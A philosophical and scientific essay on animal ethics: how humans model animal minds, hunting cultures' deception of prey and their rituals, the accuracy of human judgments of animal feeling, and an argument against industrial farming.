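# Modelling animal minds and the ethics of eating, domesticating and farming animals

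## The question, its terms and the main argument

Animal ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about how people should treat other animals. Much of it concerns whether people may kill animals for food, tame and breed them for that purpose, and raise them by industrial farming. Industrial farming, which now supplies most of the world's meat, means keeping large numbers of animals at high density, mostly indoors, and breeding and managing them for output. Philosophers have argued about meat since antiquity. They now also draw on psychology and animal welfare science, because almost every answer depends on what animals can feel and how well humans can find out.

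Humans have long been good at working out some of what animals perceive, fear and want. *On the origins of empathy for other species* (Works in Progress, 2023) describes a trick used by rabbit hunters. When a rabbit bolts, the hunter whistles, and the rabbit mistakes the sound for a hawk and freezes. The trick works best for someone with some idea of what the rabbit hears and fears. People use the same kind of knowledge to calm a horse or to see that a dog wants to go out.

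If people can tell what an animal fears and wants, does that affect whether they may kill it, tame it, or keep it in a shed with thousands of others? It may not, since knowing how a creature will react doesn't by itself mean owing it anything. Or perhaps a person who knows that a rabbit is terrified has learned a reason not to terrify it. Anyone who takes this second view still has to say how strong the reason is and what could outweigh it.

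### The terms

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) first defined "theory of mind" while asking whether a chimpanzee could understand what a human was trying to do. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a person struggling to get at bananas, then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. On their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others, including members of other species. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. Theory of mind is the ability to represent another being's perceptions, beliefs, desires and feelings, and to predict its behaviour from them. For example, a hunter uses theory of mind when whistling to make a rabbit fear a hawk.

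Premack and Woodruff deferred the question of whether the chimpanzee Sarah's inferences were accurate. They also took seriously the possibility that she was only completing familiar sequences. Both points apply to humans who infer what animals think or feel. A hunter might know only that whistling stops rabbits, and have no view about whether they feel fear. So a correct prediction is some evidence about the rabbit's mind, but it does not establish what the rabbit feels.

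Mind attribution is the judgment that a being has certain mental capacities, whether or not the judgment is correct. Spence, Osman and McElligott, in *Theory of Animal Mind*, suggest that it may come naturally to creatures who already have a theory of mind. People can judge the same animal differently in different contexts. In a 2012 experiment by Bastian and colleagues, reviewed in *Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?* (2024), meat eaters attributed less mind to farmed animals when they read that the animals would become meat than when they read that the animals were grazing in a field.

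Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure, pain and fear. A pig is sentient if it feels pain when a farmer cuts off its tail, and does not merely squeal. Chalmers notes in *Sentience and Moral Status* that some writers use the word for consciousness of any kind, and others only for the capacity for pleasure and suffering. He thinks that a conscious being with no pleasure or pain would still matter morally. Pigs and hens are not plausible examples of such a being, and the argument about farming depends on the narrower sense.

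Intelligence, by contrast, is the capacity to learn, remember, reason and solve problems. Jones observes in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status* that many people believe more intelligent beings count for more, though few could say why. The philosopher Tyler Doggett, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism*, cites evidence that chickens can do simple arithmetic and take another's visual perspective. But a hen that failed every such test might feel a broken bone just as keenly. Intelligence can still change what a being suffers from. A person can dread an operation for months, which a hen presumably cannot, but a captured animal may be afraid because nobody can explain to it that its captor means it no harm.

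A being has moral status when there are moral reasons, for its own sake, to treat it in some ways and not in others. If a dog has moral status, a man who kicks his neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* distinguishes two readings of this definition. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much welfare they bring about overall, take it to mean that the dog's pleasures and pains count towards that total along with everyone else's. On the non-utilitarian reading, people have reasons to act for the dog's sake that come before any such calculation and may conflict with its result. Some philosophers add that moral status comes in degrees. In one of the entry's examples, a farmer need not share food fairly between his cows and his chickens, though he would have to between people.

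A moral patient is a being that can be wronged and whose interests count for its own sake. A deer is a moral patient if hurting it for no good reason wrongs the deer. A moral agent is a being that can be held responsible for how it treats others. An ordinary adult human is both, but a wolf, in Jones's example, is not a moral agent, because it would make no sense to blame it for killing cattle.

*Animal Mind and Animal Ethics* (Francescotti, 2007) connects moral agency with theory of mind. Arguably a being can be a moral agent only if it can think about the welfare of others, and therefore about their mental states. It is hard to establish that any animal does this. A plover that feigns a broken wing to draw a fox from her nest may intend the fox to believe something false, may only want it to go away, or may not be thinking about it at all. There is no such doubt about humans. A farmer can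 know that a sow is frightened, so he is morally responsible in a way that a wolf is not.

Welfare, finally, is how well an animal's life goes for the animal. According to Doggett, people who study animal welfare largely agree on its ingredients: good feelings and the absence of bad ones, health, and the chance to behave as the species typically does. These can conflict. A pig on pasture can root in the soil, but it also faces weather and predators that a shed would protect it from.

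### How the debate reached its present form

The best-known case against animal minds comes from René Descartes's *Correspondence*. In a letter to the English philosopher Henry More in February 1649, he called the belief that animals think a prejudice that everyone acquires in childhood. People see that animals have organs and movements like their own, and infer that a similar soul causes the movements. But human bodies also move without thought, he argued, as in convulsions, and if craftsmen can build automata, nature can presumably build better ones. Above all, no animal uses real speech, which Descartes took to be the only certain sign of thought. He granted that he could not prove animals thoughtless, "since the human mind doesn't reach into their hearts", and he allowed them sensation insofar as it depends on a bodily organ. Scholars dispute how much feeling that leaves them. *Descartes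 on Animals* (Harrison 1992) supports John Cottingham's reading, on which nothing Descartes wrote committed him to the view that animals do not feel. Descartes did tell More that his opinion freed people from any suspicion of crime when they ate or killed animals.

Henry More objected that the same reasoning would deny thought to infants. Descartes answered that infants share the nature of adults, whereas animals never develop far enough to give any sure sign of thought. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, later used infants to argue in animals' favour. In his *Letter to the editor of the Morning Chronicle* (1825), he remarked that an adult dog or horse has more intelligence than a human baby has for months after birth. He had already rejected reason and speech as tests of who deserves protection in 1789, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The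 Moral Status of Animals* reproduces, and had asked of animals instead, "Can they suffer?"

Bentham defended practices including eating animals, working them and hunting them, according to *Bentham on the Moral and Legal Status of Animals*. He thought that death at human hands was usually quicker and less painful than death in nature, and that animals did not anticipate it long beforehand. He could find no such excuse for tormenting them.

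In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer applied Bentham's test to modern farming. His principle of equal consideration of interests requires people to give equal weight to the like interests of all whom their acts affect. It does not require the same treatment for everyone, since a pig, for example, has no interest in voting. But a pig's interest in avoiding pain counts as much as a person's interest in avoiding similar pain. Discounting the pig's interest because of its species is speciesism, a word the campaigner Richard Ryder coined in the 1970s. Because Singer's approach weighs interests against each other, it can justify painlessly killing a contented animal to feed people who would otherwise go hungry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

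The American philosopher Tom Regan thought the weighing itself was a mistake. He used the term "subjects-of-a-life" for animals that have beliefs, desires, memory, a sense of their own future and a welfare that matters to them. He argued that they all have equal inherent value, and that treating them as resources violates their rights however many people benefit. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (1985) therefore called for an end to all commercial animal agriculture and to commercial and sport hunting, and he rejected the compromise of condemning factory farms while sparing traditional ones. Singer and Regan therefore disagree about killing, but both oppose industrial farming, and one can argue against it without adopting either theory.

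### The main argument

The case has five premises.

1. Humans can model animal minds with some accuracy.
2. These models, once scientists have checked them, show that the animals people commonly eat are sentient.
3. Whoever can foresee that an act will make another being suffer needs an adequate reason for doing it.
4. Taste, price and custom are not adequate reasons where good alternatives exist.
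5. Industrial farming causes such suffering, and does so for the sake of taste, price and custom.

Therefore industrial farming is wrong, at least where good alternatives exist.

The last three premises closely follow an argument that Doggett sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The argument is that it is wrong to cause animals pain while raising them for food when alternatives are readily available, and that industrial farming does this. The two premises about reading minds explain how people know that the animals are in pain, and why they cannot claim not to know.

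The claim that humans can model animal minds is a modest one. It requires people to get only fairly coarse things right, for instance that a pig feels pain when someone cuts off its tail, or that a hen suffers when it cannot get away from the birds pecking at it. Philosophers have long doubted whether anyone can say exactly what an animal believes. Francescotti discusses Donald Davidson's example of a dog that has chased a cat up a tree. Perhaps nobody could ever tell whether the dog believes that the cat went up that oak, up the oldest tree in sight, or up the same tree as last time, but nothing about farming depends on the answer. An error about whether the pig feels pain or the hen suffers would defeat the argument, which is why it needs the check by science.

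The rule against causing pain without an adequate reason still permits some pain, such as that of a vaccination that protects a cat from disease. Bentham gave an early version of the rule in a letter of 1825. He did not object to painful medical experiments on dogs if they had a definite object, useful to mankind, and a fair prospect of achieving it. He considered it cruel to knowingly cause any being pain without the prospect of a greater good. Those who hold that people owe animals nothing directly will reject the rule for animals, though few would reject it for humans. Those who accept it give different reasons why needless hurting is wrong. Singer appeals to the equal weight of like suffering, while others whom Doggett cites call needless hurting impious or cruel.

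Most of the moral disagreement is about taste, price and custom. These are real interests that a utilitarian has to count, as are some that the premise leaves out, such as the livelihoods of farmers and of the industries that depend on them. A defender of industrial farming can reasonably object that the argument is incomplete until it includes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the outcome as largely an empirical matter, and finds it reasonable to predict that the animals' suffering exceeds what people would lose by changing their ways. The condition about alternatives also limits the conclusion. Some people could eat rice and kale instead of chicken tomorrow, but others have no adequate substitute available, and the argument does not condemn a farm that feeds only them.

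The least contested step in the argument is that industrial farms cause suffering. Doggett finds nobody in the current literature who accepts that animals feel but denies that these farms make them suffer. He reports that the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk think such farming is impossible without quite a bit of pain.

The conclusion covers only one way of producing meat. A hunter can in principle kill a free-living deer painlessly, so an objection to hunting as such needs the further premise that killing an animal wrongs it even when it does not suffer. Keeping a tame animal need not hurt it either, so an objection to domestication needs a premise about control, or about whether the food and protection people provide can justify later killing it. Someone who eats a pork chop has not personally hurt any pig, so an objection to eating farmed meat needs a premise that connects what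 the eater does with what the farmer did.

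## How hunting cultures model the minds of their prey

### What a hunter has to know

A hunter who deceives an animal, for example with a rabbit whistle, has to be right about what the animal perceives, what it fears or wants, and what it will do next.

Some hunters in the Amazon exploit the way animals respond to each other's cries. In a story retold by Works in Progress, the anthropologist Michael Alvard went out with a Piro hunter in Peru, who offered to show him how one man with a blowgun could kill a whole flock of birds. The hunter wounded one bird with a dart and the others fled. When the wounded bird called from the forest floor, the flock came back and he shot another. The birds kept fleeing and returning until he had killed them all. Sirionó hunters imitate the cry of a newborn alligator, or make a real one cry, and club the mother when she comes out of the water to fetch it.

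A hunter stalking in disguise has to deceive the animal for longer. In winter, Chukchi hunters in Siberia crawled towards seals in sealskin hats shaped like a seal's head, occasionally scratching the ice with a tool fitted with seal claws. They had to keep track of how they looked and sounded to the seal until they were close enough to throw a harpoon.

As with the rabbit whistle, a successful trick does not prove that the hunter thinks about minds. Even some very simple animals send their prey false signals, which biologists call "aggressive mimicry". *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner and colleagues, 2023) describes spiders that fake vibrations on the webs of other spiders, herons that fish with bread or feathers as bait, and shrikes that copy the alarm calls of small birds. The words and rituals of some human hunters are better evidence,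 and they show that these hunters knowingly use theory of mind. A trapper among the Yukaghirs, a small ethnic group in north-eastern Siberia, told the Danish anthropologist Rane Willerslev that one has to ask oneself what would attract one's curiosity as a sable. The Mbuti, who forage in the forests of Central Africa, have rituals that are supposed to give a hunter the animal's senses, so that he can deceive it and foresee its movements.

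### Was prey the first victim of human deception?

To find out how common such deception is, Moser and colleagues searched the Human Relations Area Files, a database of anthropologists' accounts that then covered 326 societies. They looked for words built on "deceive", "deception", "decoy", "imitate", "lure" and "mimic", which returned nearly 2,900 paragraphs containing 357 examples of people deceiving prey, from 145 societies. They avoided search words such as "trap" and "snare" because they wanted cases in which people send an animal a false signal rather than merely hide from it. They coded each example for the prey, the sense the trick exploited, and whether the hunter used his own body or worked through a tool or another animal. Over a third of the tricks used sound and just under a third used sight. In slightly more than half, the hunter gave the signal with his own body.

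The total of 357 somewhat overstates how much mind-reading goes on, because it includes baited fishing lines and torches that draw fish to the surface at night. These require little knowledge of a fish beyond what it eats or swims towards. Without the fishing examples, 283 remain. The count of 145 societies, however, is a minimum, because some ethnographers mentioned hunting only in passing and may not have recorded deception where it occurred. For the same reason, Moser and colleagues warn against comparing how much different societies deceive their prey. They found deception in 51 of the database's 58 hunter-gatherer societies and in only 54 of the 189 that live mainly by herding, farming or mixed means, but anthropologists presumably write more about hunting where people live by it.

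Moser and colleagues use the survey to support the hypothesis that human deception began with early humans fooling their prey, and that people later turned the skill on each other. The social brain hypothesis, a popular theory, instead holds that humans evolved large brains to cope with life in large groups, which included outwitting one another. Moser and colleagues reason mainly that as false signals become more common within a group, listeners stop trusting them or get better at spotting them, so most communication within a species stays honest. Prey animals meet human hunters less often and have fewer chances to adjust. Early humans had also begun to depend on meat, and the places where they killed animals suggest that they hunted from ambush, where a lure would have helped.

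The survey cannot show which came first. Ethnographers recorded people of recent centuries, whose minds were fully modern, and a practice may be found almost everywhere either because it is very old or because any people who hunt will soon discover it. The oldest decoys that Moser and colleagues mention were made about 3,000 years ago, long after human minds had taken their present form. The researchers concede that nobody knows whether the practice arose early or late.

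Evidence from other primates seems to count against Moser and colleagues. They note that monkeys give false alarm calls to distract rivals from food, yet their review of animals that lure prey by imitation includes no monkeys or apes. Simple deception of one's own species is therefore probably older than deception of prey, though hunting may still have sharpened it in humans. In his master's thesis, *Aggressive Mimicry as a Human Hunting Strategy* (2019), Moser had objected that the link between brain size and group size in primates does not show which caused the other. He also cited research in which diet predicted primates' brain size better than social life did. But that finding would fit any theory that stresses the difficulty of getting food, including one that involves no deception of animals.

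The British archaeologist Steven Mithen thinks that people first read the minds of other people and only later those of animals. He argues that early humans had separate "intelligences" for dealing with each other, making tools and understanding the natural world. Part of his evidence, given in *Cognitive Archaeology, Evolutionary Psychology and Cultural Transmission* (Mithen 1997), is that Neanderthals worked stone with great skill and must have known their prey intimately, but hunted with remarkably simple weapons. Perhaps they could not combine the two kinds of knowledge. In *The Early Prehistory of Human Social Behaviour* (Mithen 1996), he dates the joining of these intelligences to around 50,000 years ago, after which people could think about a bear or an elk with the concepts they used for a neighbour. Chimpanzees may be good at judging what other chimpanzees want, but he thinks it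 highly doubtful that they ascribe desires to other species.

Mithen calls the new ability "anthropomorphic thinking". According to Serpell, in *One Man's Meat*, Mithen means that people use their knowledge of what it is like to be a living, sentient creature to infer comparable states in other species. Mithen does not intend the phrase as a criticism, although anthropomorphism usually means ascribing human mental states to an animal without good evidence. The ability began as a by-product of people's awareness of their own minds and spread because those who had it hunted better.

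### Sympathy, guilt and ritual

James Serpell, who studies relations between people and animals, argues that thinking of animals in human terms made people better hunters but also made killing harder to bear. He supposes that before humans could think this way, they had no more qualms about their prey than a cat has about a mouse. Once they could, the rules that forbid murder began to apply to animals as well, at least in part. Serpell calls the result "zoocentric sympathy", the tendency to identify with other species and to feel culpable for harming them. Hunters who live on meat cannot give up killing, so in his view they develop customs that make the guilt bearable.

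The Koyukon of Alaska believe that animals have spirits that watch how people behave and punish disrespect with illness, or with bad luck in hunting that species for months or years. Koyukon hunters do not boast, take great pains to avoid wasting meat, and pursue a wounded animal however long it takes. They may burn an animal's bones, or leave them in remote places where nobody will disturb them.

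On Serpell's theory, other customs reduce the number of animals a hunter has to worry about. Among the Aranda of central Australia, each person has a totem, usually an animal species, which depends on where their mother was when she first realised she was pregnant. A member of the emu clan may eat a little emu but avoids the fat, which is apparently the best part, and the men of the clan hold ceremonies to keep emus plentiful. They have no comparable duties to other species. Serpell suggests that respecting one species gives a person a "permit" to kill the rest with a clear conscience.

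Young Ojibwa men in Minnesota and Wisconsin fasted alone in the forest until they had visions of a guardian spirit, or *manito*, usually the spiritual prototype of an animal species. The spirit promised help in return for ritual duties. Some hunters refused to eat their guardian's species, while others expected more success in hunting it, such as trapping beavers with the help of a beaver spirit. After a kill, hunters performed rites so that the animal's essence would return to its *manito* and speak well of them.

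Several commentators on Serpell's essay doubted that guilt explains all this. The anthropologist Shepard Krech thinks that many North American rites aimed at a steady supply of game. Some peoples placed a beaver's bones in a tree or in water because they believed the beaver would then return to be killed again. Krech adds that Inupiat hunters sometimes played with animals they had snared, and that hunters on the plains ran down every buffalo in a trapped herd so that none could warn other buffalo. Pat Shipman, also an anthropologist, suggests that fear is older than guilt, since people often surround dangerous and uncertain undertakings with ritual. Serpell answers that this doesn't explain why hunters fear the animal's spirit in particular, unless they already feel guilty about its death. He quotes an Inuit shaman who told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that life's greatest peril is that "human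 food consists entirely of souls".

Serpell's answer is only partly convincing, because people can fear the revenge of someone they don't pity. The buffalo hunters believed the buffalo had minds, and this made them kill more thoroughly. So the rites are good evidence that hunters attribute minds to their prey, but weaker evidence that they feel guilty. The hunters' own words are better evidence of guilt. One Yukaghir told Willerslev that when he killed an elk or a bear he sometimes felt he had killed a human being, and that he had to banish the thought or go mad from shame. A Semai trapper in Malaysia said of deceiving animals that "you know that it is a bad thing to do".

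A few such statements cannot support a theory about every culture, so the psychologist Hal Herzog proposed testing whether peoples who depend more on hunting have more and stricter meat taboos. Serpell did not expect this, because people who live on game may be unable to give up eating any species. He suggested looking instead for a society of subsistence hunters who kill without any qualms or ritual precautions, but said he had not found one. Finding such a society would count against his theory, but failing to find one would not show that all the others take precautions out of guilt rather than fear.

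### The hunter who becomes an elk

Among the Yukaghirs, sympathy with prey is closely linked to deceiving it. They live by hunting and fishing, and above all by hunting elk (called moose in North America). According to Willerslev's *Not Animal, Not Not-Animal* (2004), they regard elk, reindeer, bears, wolves and a few other animals as persons, but rarely fish or insects. An elk hunter moves, smells and sounds like an elk to draw the animal into the open. If he reveals his intention to kill, the elk will run or attack him. But the Yukaghirs believe that if he loses himself completely in the imitation, he may turn into an elk. Willerslev says that the hunter therefore needs a "double perspective", taking the animal's point of view while remaining a man who means to shoot it.

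An old hunter told Willerslev what happens when this fails. The hunter had followed reindeer for hours when he met an old man who left reindeer tracks and led him to a camp where people grunted and ate moss. He began to forget things, including his wife's name. He slipped away after what seemed like a week, but his village told him he had been gone for more than a month. Other elders told Willerslev much the same story as a myth, so it is better evidence of what Yukaghirs think the danger is than of one man's experience. A young companion saw another danger when he and Willerslev were trapping sables so successfully that they hardly stopped to eat or rest. He said they were turning into greedy predators, like wolves, and proposed that they stop hunting for a week.

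After killing a bear, Yukaghirs bow and ask it, "Grandfather, who did this to you?", then blame a Russian or someone from a neighbouring people. They put out its eyes while croaking like ravens, so that it will think a bird blinded it. Willerslev once watched an elderly hunter do this while a younger one shouted to the bear not to be fooled and named the old man as the killer. Both men burst out laughing, and the old hunter, still laughing, told the other to build the platform for the bear's bones.

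Willerslev had left such incidents out of his books because they could undermine his argument that anthropologists should take beliefs like these seriously. *Laughing at the Spirits in North Siberia* (Willerslev 2012) concludes that Yukaghirs believe in the spirits but do not accept their authority as fully as the ritual language suggests. The hunter deceives the living animal, then deceives its spirit to escape revenge. This is evidence against reading the ritual simply as remorse, at least in this case. It does not rule out the shame that another Yukaghir described, since people can joke about things that trouble them.

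### Is sympathy for prey an accident?

A rival explanation is that humans evolved to care about relatives and allies, and that this feeling is imprecise enough to extend to animals, so hunting played no part in the origin of sympathy. Works in Progress rejects this explanation. It argues mainly that hunters in many cultures feel guilty, so the feeling must be old and cannot come from modern people's isolation from killing. But sympathy that arose as a by-product of human social life could be just as old.

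Some evidence supports the spillover view. *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* reports an online survey in which 3,500 people answered questions about photographs of different organisms. Empathy scores fell with the time since a species' ancestors split from those of humans, until they levelled off at a minimum. We would expect this if empathy evolved for humans and is triggered by resemblance to them. The Yukaghirs eat elk, bears and fish, and they see persons in elk and bears but hardly ever in fish, which fits the same pattern. But this also fits Willerslev's explanation, because hunters have to act like elk to catch them but don't need to act like fish to set a net.

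The dispute is easier to settle if one separates perspective-taking from sympathy, since writers often call both empathy. Throop and Zahavi, in *Dark and Bright Empathy*, criticise later work by Willerslev for running together empathy, imaginative perspective-taking and other ways of understanding people. Taking an animal's perspective helps a hunter predict what it will do, but feeling sorry for it does not help him, and Serpell admits that it is hard to see what a hunter could gain from remorse. So even if hunting did improve people's ability to think like their prey, sympathy could still be a side effect. Bradshaw and Paul, in *Could empathy for animals have been an adaptation*, suggest that people in many cultures, including hunter-gatherers, raise young animals because they redirect the care that evolved for human infants, and that empathy with animals may also have given some groups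 an advantage in hunting and later in herding. Sympathy makes more sense in a herder, because he has to keep his animals alive before he kills them.

In a comment on Serpell's essay, Boria Sax, who writes about animals in human culture, questioned two of its assumptions. He doubted that humans are the only predators that enter into the minds of their prey, since wolves, dolphins and ravens hunt together in ways that suggest they may do so too. He also argued that empathy need not aim at sparing pain, since crowds once watched public executions and people enjoy horror films. A wolf might feel the pain of the elk it kills and find it invigorating. Sax also took seriously the Plains Indian belief that animals offer themselves to the hunter, in which case the hunter would have little to feel guilty about.

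Serpell replied that many mammals, including mice, can catch each other's emotions, but that he knew of no animal besides humans that feels guilty for harming members of another species. He found it hard to reconcile prey that volunteers for death with evolution, or an exhilarated wolf with most definitions of empathy. Serpell has the better case on other predators, since wolves could hunt together by anticipating how an elk will move, without any idea of what it feels. Sax's point about pain is harder to dismiss by appealing to a definition of empathy. The Piro hunter used the flock's response to a bird in distress to kill every bird in it, so understanding an animal's distress does not by itself make anyone merciful.

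### What follows from an origin

Another commentator, the philosopher Joel Marks, complained that the discussion of Serpell's essay kept sliding between feeling guilty and being guilty. Either can occur without the other. An Aranda hunter's respect for his totem, the emu, may ease his conscience about killing a kangaroo, but if the killing wrongs the kangaroo, that respect does not put it right. A Yukaghir may feel like a murderer after shooting an elk and have done nothing wrong. If Serpell and Mithen are right, they have explained why killing animals troubles people, but they have not shown whether it is wrong, and so whether people may hunt.

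Their theory does not discredit the feeling either, because a response can go beyond the purpose for which it evolved and still be correct. Serpell remarks that, from an evolutionary point of view, sympathy for animals looks at first like a mistake, since it seems to apply to other species a response that evolved for dealing with people. The seven times table is correct even though, as Mithen observes, Stone Age hunters are unlikely to have needed it and people have no special mental equipment for learning it. A hunter who feels he has wronged a deer may likewise be right, but only if the deer has something to lose, such as freedom from pain or the rest of its life, and only if its loss gives him a reason not to shoot.

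## How accurate human readings of animal minds are

Whether a deer has anything to lose is a question of fact, and people can get the answer wrong in two ways. One is anthropomorphism, which is seeing human feelings in the deer without good evidence. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) named the opposite mistake anthropodenial, which is refusing to ascribe to animals mental states that they share with humans.

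Primatologists who have watched rhesus monkeys for many hours know that the monkeys bare their teeth when something intimidates them. A visitor who sees this grin may correctly think that the monkey feels something but mistake the feeling for delight.

De Waal's example of possible anthropodenial is the gorilla Binti Jua. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell about twenty feet into the gorilla enclosure at a Chicago zoo, and she picked him up, cradled him and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that her maternal instinct was confused, since people had raised her and taught her parenting with a stuffed animal. De Waal answered that nobody would raise such doubts about a person who rescued a dog, whatever that person's upbringing. He also found it hard to believe that she mistook a blond boy in sneakers for a young gorilla when she had her own infant on her back. His objection to the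 double standard is fair, but he admits that he does not know what she was thinking.

### Whether denial is the safer mistake

Psychologists have often treated anthropodenial as a less serious error than anthropomorphism. Much of the authority for this comes from C. Lloyd Morgan, a British pioneer of the study of animal minds. His 1894 rule, known as Morgan's canon, was that nobody should explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one would account for it. Morgan's dog learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it first lifted the latch by accident and came to repeat what had worked, though a stranger might have supposed that it understood latches.

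Most psychologists now read Morgan's canon as a preference for simpler explanations. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that different measures of simplicity can favour different explanations. Suppose a chimpanzee passes a test that people solve by reasoning about causes. The explanation that credits it with the fewest abilities is that it learned by trial and error. But humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor six to eight million years ago, and the explanation that needs the fewest evolutionary changes may be that both inherited causal reasoning from it. Sober argues that simplicity makes a theory more plausible only given background assumptions about the particular case. So a scientist who rejects the richer explanation needs a reason as much as one who accepts it.

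Sober has since come to view Morgan's reasoning more favourably. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace the canon to two of Morgan's assumptions: that any animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces a behaviour, that behaviour is no evidence of an advantage from the higher one. They do not defend the canon itself. Applied to pain, the argument would also need the assumption that feeling pain adds nothing useful to an unfelt reflex, which is far from obvious. An animal that only pulls its foot away from a thorn is worse off than one that also remembers the place and rests the foot, and feeling pain may be what makes an animal remember and rest.

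In practice psychologists tend to apply the canon only to animals. Dewey, in *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors*, notes that those who explain an ape's behaviour as habit often explain the same behaviour in a person as reasoning, even where habit would be enough. Other researchers begin with the human explanation and change it when it fails. They might first suppose that the grinning monkey is happy, then notice that it retreats, and conclude that it is submitting. Dewey thinks both biases are useful as long as the two groups compete.

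This may be good advice for a scientific community, but a farmer deciding whether to give a calf a painkiller cannot wait for the competition to finish. Andrews and Huss (2014) argue in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis* that psychologists' habit of preferring a missed discovery to a false one does not justify preferring anthropodenial, which they call anthropectomy, to anthropomorphism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* explains that how much evidence to demand depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. Treating a calf that isn't in pain wastes a dose of medicine, which is a smaller harm than leaving a calf to suffer.

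### Where ordinary judgment fails

People attribute minds very readily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving geometrical shapes, and almost every viewer described the shapes as doing things like fighting or chasing one another. This readiness could lead people to see feelings in an animal that has none, but looking for the wrong signs may be a more common problem.

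In *Animal rights, animal minds and human mindreading*, Mameli and Bortolotti (2006) draw on what scientists know about the evolution and structure of human mindreading to conclude that people's ascriptions of mental states to animals are "very inaccurate". One reason is that people use their own minds as a model. Spence and colleagues point out that this also contaminates judgments about other humans, but a person who has been misread can say so. Because hens can't, someone may keep them for thirty years without finding out that he has misunderstood them.

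Greenall and colleagues (2022, *Royal Society Open Science*) played the calls of pigs, cattle, horses, goats and two wild relatives to 1,024 people from 48 countries. The listeners correctly judged whether an animal was in a pleasant or unpleasant situation about 55 per cent of the time, and how excited it was about 54 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. People did better in *Humans can identify reward-related call types of chickens* (McGrath and colleagues, 2024), where 69 per cent of 194 participants could tell whether a chicken sounded excited or displeased.

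Animal calls do seem to contain information that people miss. In *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*, Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025) trained a program that sorted the calls of seven hoofed species into pleasant and unpleasant with about 89 per cent accuracy. Researchers had labelled the calls by the situations in which they recorded them, so the program learned to recognise those situations, and its accuracy is not direct evidence of what the animals felt.

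People can misjudge the feelings of even familiar animals. In *Barking Up the Wrong Tree*, Molinaro and Wynne (2025) showed people videos of a dog in pleasant and unpleasant situations, such as being offered a treat or facing a vacuum cleaner, and edited some of them so that the dog appeared to be reacting to something else. Viewers judged the dog's mood largely by what they thought was happening around it. This can still lead to accurate judgments, since a vacuum cleaner is a real clue to how a dog feels. But a person who assumes a farm shed is comfortable is likely to think the animals in it are comfortable too.

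Animals' looks also mislead people. In a survey that Spence and colleagues cite, 72 per cent of people thought chimpanzees have a human-like capacity for pain, while only 30 per cent thought worms feel even moderate pain. According to *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind*, people rate the minds of mammals highest, then those of birds, fish and insects, and they favour dogs and cats over similar species. *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* attributes people's sympathy for mammals to their human-like eyes, mouths and ways of moving. Kasperbauer (2014), in *Perceiving Nonhumans*, argues that people ascribe pain only in response to a narrow range of behaviour, mostly in animals that look and act like people.

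Likeness to humans is some evidence about an animal's mind, because a close relative of humans probably has a similar nervous system. But a fish in pain has no eyebrows to raise and makes no cry that people can hear, and neither fact is evidence about its nerves. Cuteness can make people see distress that isn't there, because a seal pup's large eyes and round head bring out the care they feel for babies, whether or not the pup is in trouble. Disgust probably lowers estimates of animal minds, since people credit pests with less mind than other animals, and Kasperbauer argues that it is one of the obstacles to taking animals seriously. Appetite lowers estimates too. In Bastian's research, meat eaters attributed less mind to animals that were going to be turned into meat.

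Even a perfect observer who knew everything about how a bat's ears and brain work could still be unable to imagine from the inside how it perceives its surroundings through echoes. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel raised this further limit in 1974 by asking what it is like to be a bat. De Waal adds the example of the star-nosed mole, which feels tiny textures in mud with twenty-two tentacles around its nostrils. He thinks apes are much easier to understand, because their senses are essentially the same as ours.

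Nagel doubted that humans can know exactly what a bat's experiences are like, but he did not doubt that bats have them. His argument therefore does not rule out knowing that an animal is in pain. A person who has never given birth can know that labour hurts without knowing exactly what it feels like.

Mameli and Bortolotti think that scientific studies can make people's readings more accurate but cannot by themselves establish which mental properties matter morally. In experiments, for example, scrub jays do not go back for hidden worms that will have rotted, which suggests that they remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago. But no experiment could establish whether having such a memory makes it worse to kill a jay.

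### Evidence that does not depend on sympathy

An animal may respond to injury without feeling anything. Nerves that detect damage can trigger a reflex through the spinal cord, so people pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel the burn. Biologists call the detection of damage nociception, to distinguish it from pain. To find out whether a response is more than a reflex, they look at what an animal gives up to avoid a harmful stimulus, whether it seeks out painkillers, which places it avoids afterwards, and how it reacts to a signal that could predict something good or bad.

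Raj and Gregory (1995) tested whether pigs would breathe carbon dioxide, which many slaughterhouses use to stun them, in order to eat apples. They trained pigs to feed from a box and then filled it with different gases. Most pigs kept feeding in 90 per cent argon, which has no smell and displaces oxygen. They avoided 90 per cent carbon dioxide, even after 24 hours without food. The pigs disliked something about breathing carbon dioxide more than they wanted the apples. They were evidently not responding to danger as such, since both gases would have made them unconscious.

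Millsopp and Laming (2008), in *Trade-offs between feeding and shock avoidance in goldfish*, gave fish electric shocks in the part of the tank where they fed. The goldfish fed there less when the shocks were stronger, but came back more when they had gone longer without food. A fixed reflex would not vary with hunger, so the fish seem to weigh their need for food against avoiding the shock.

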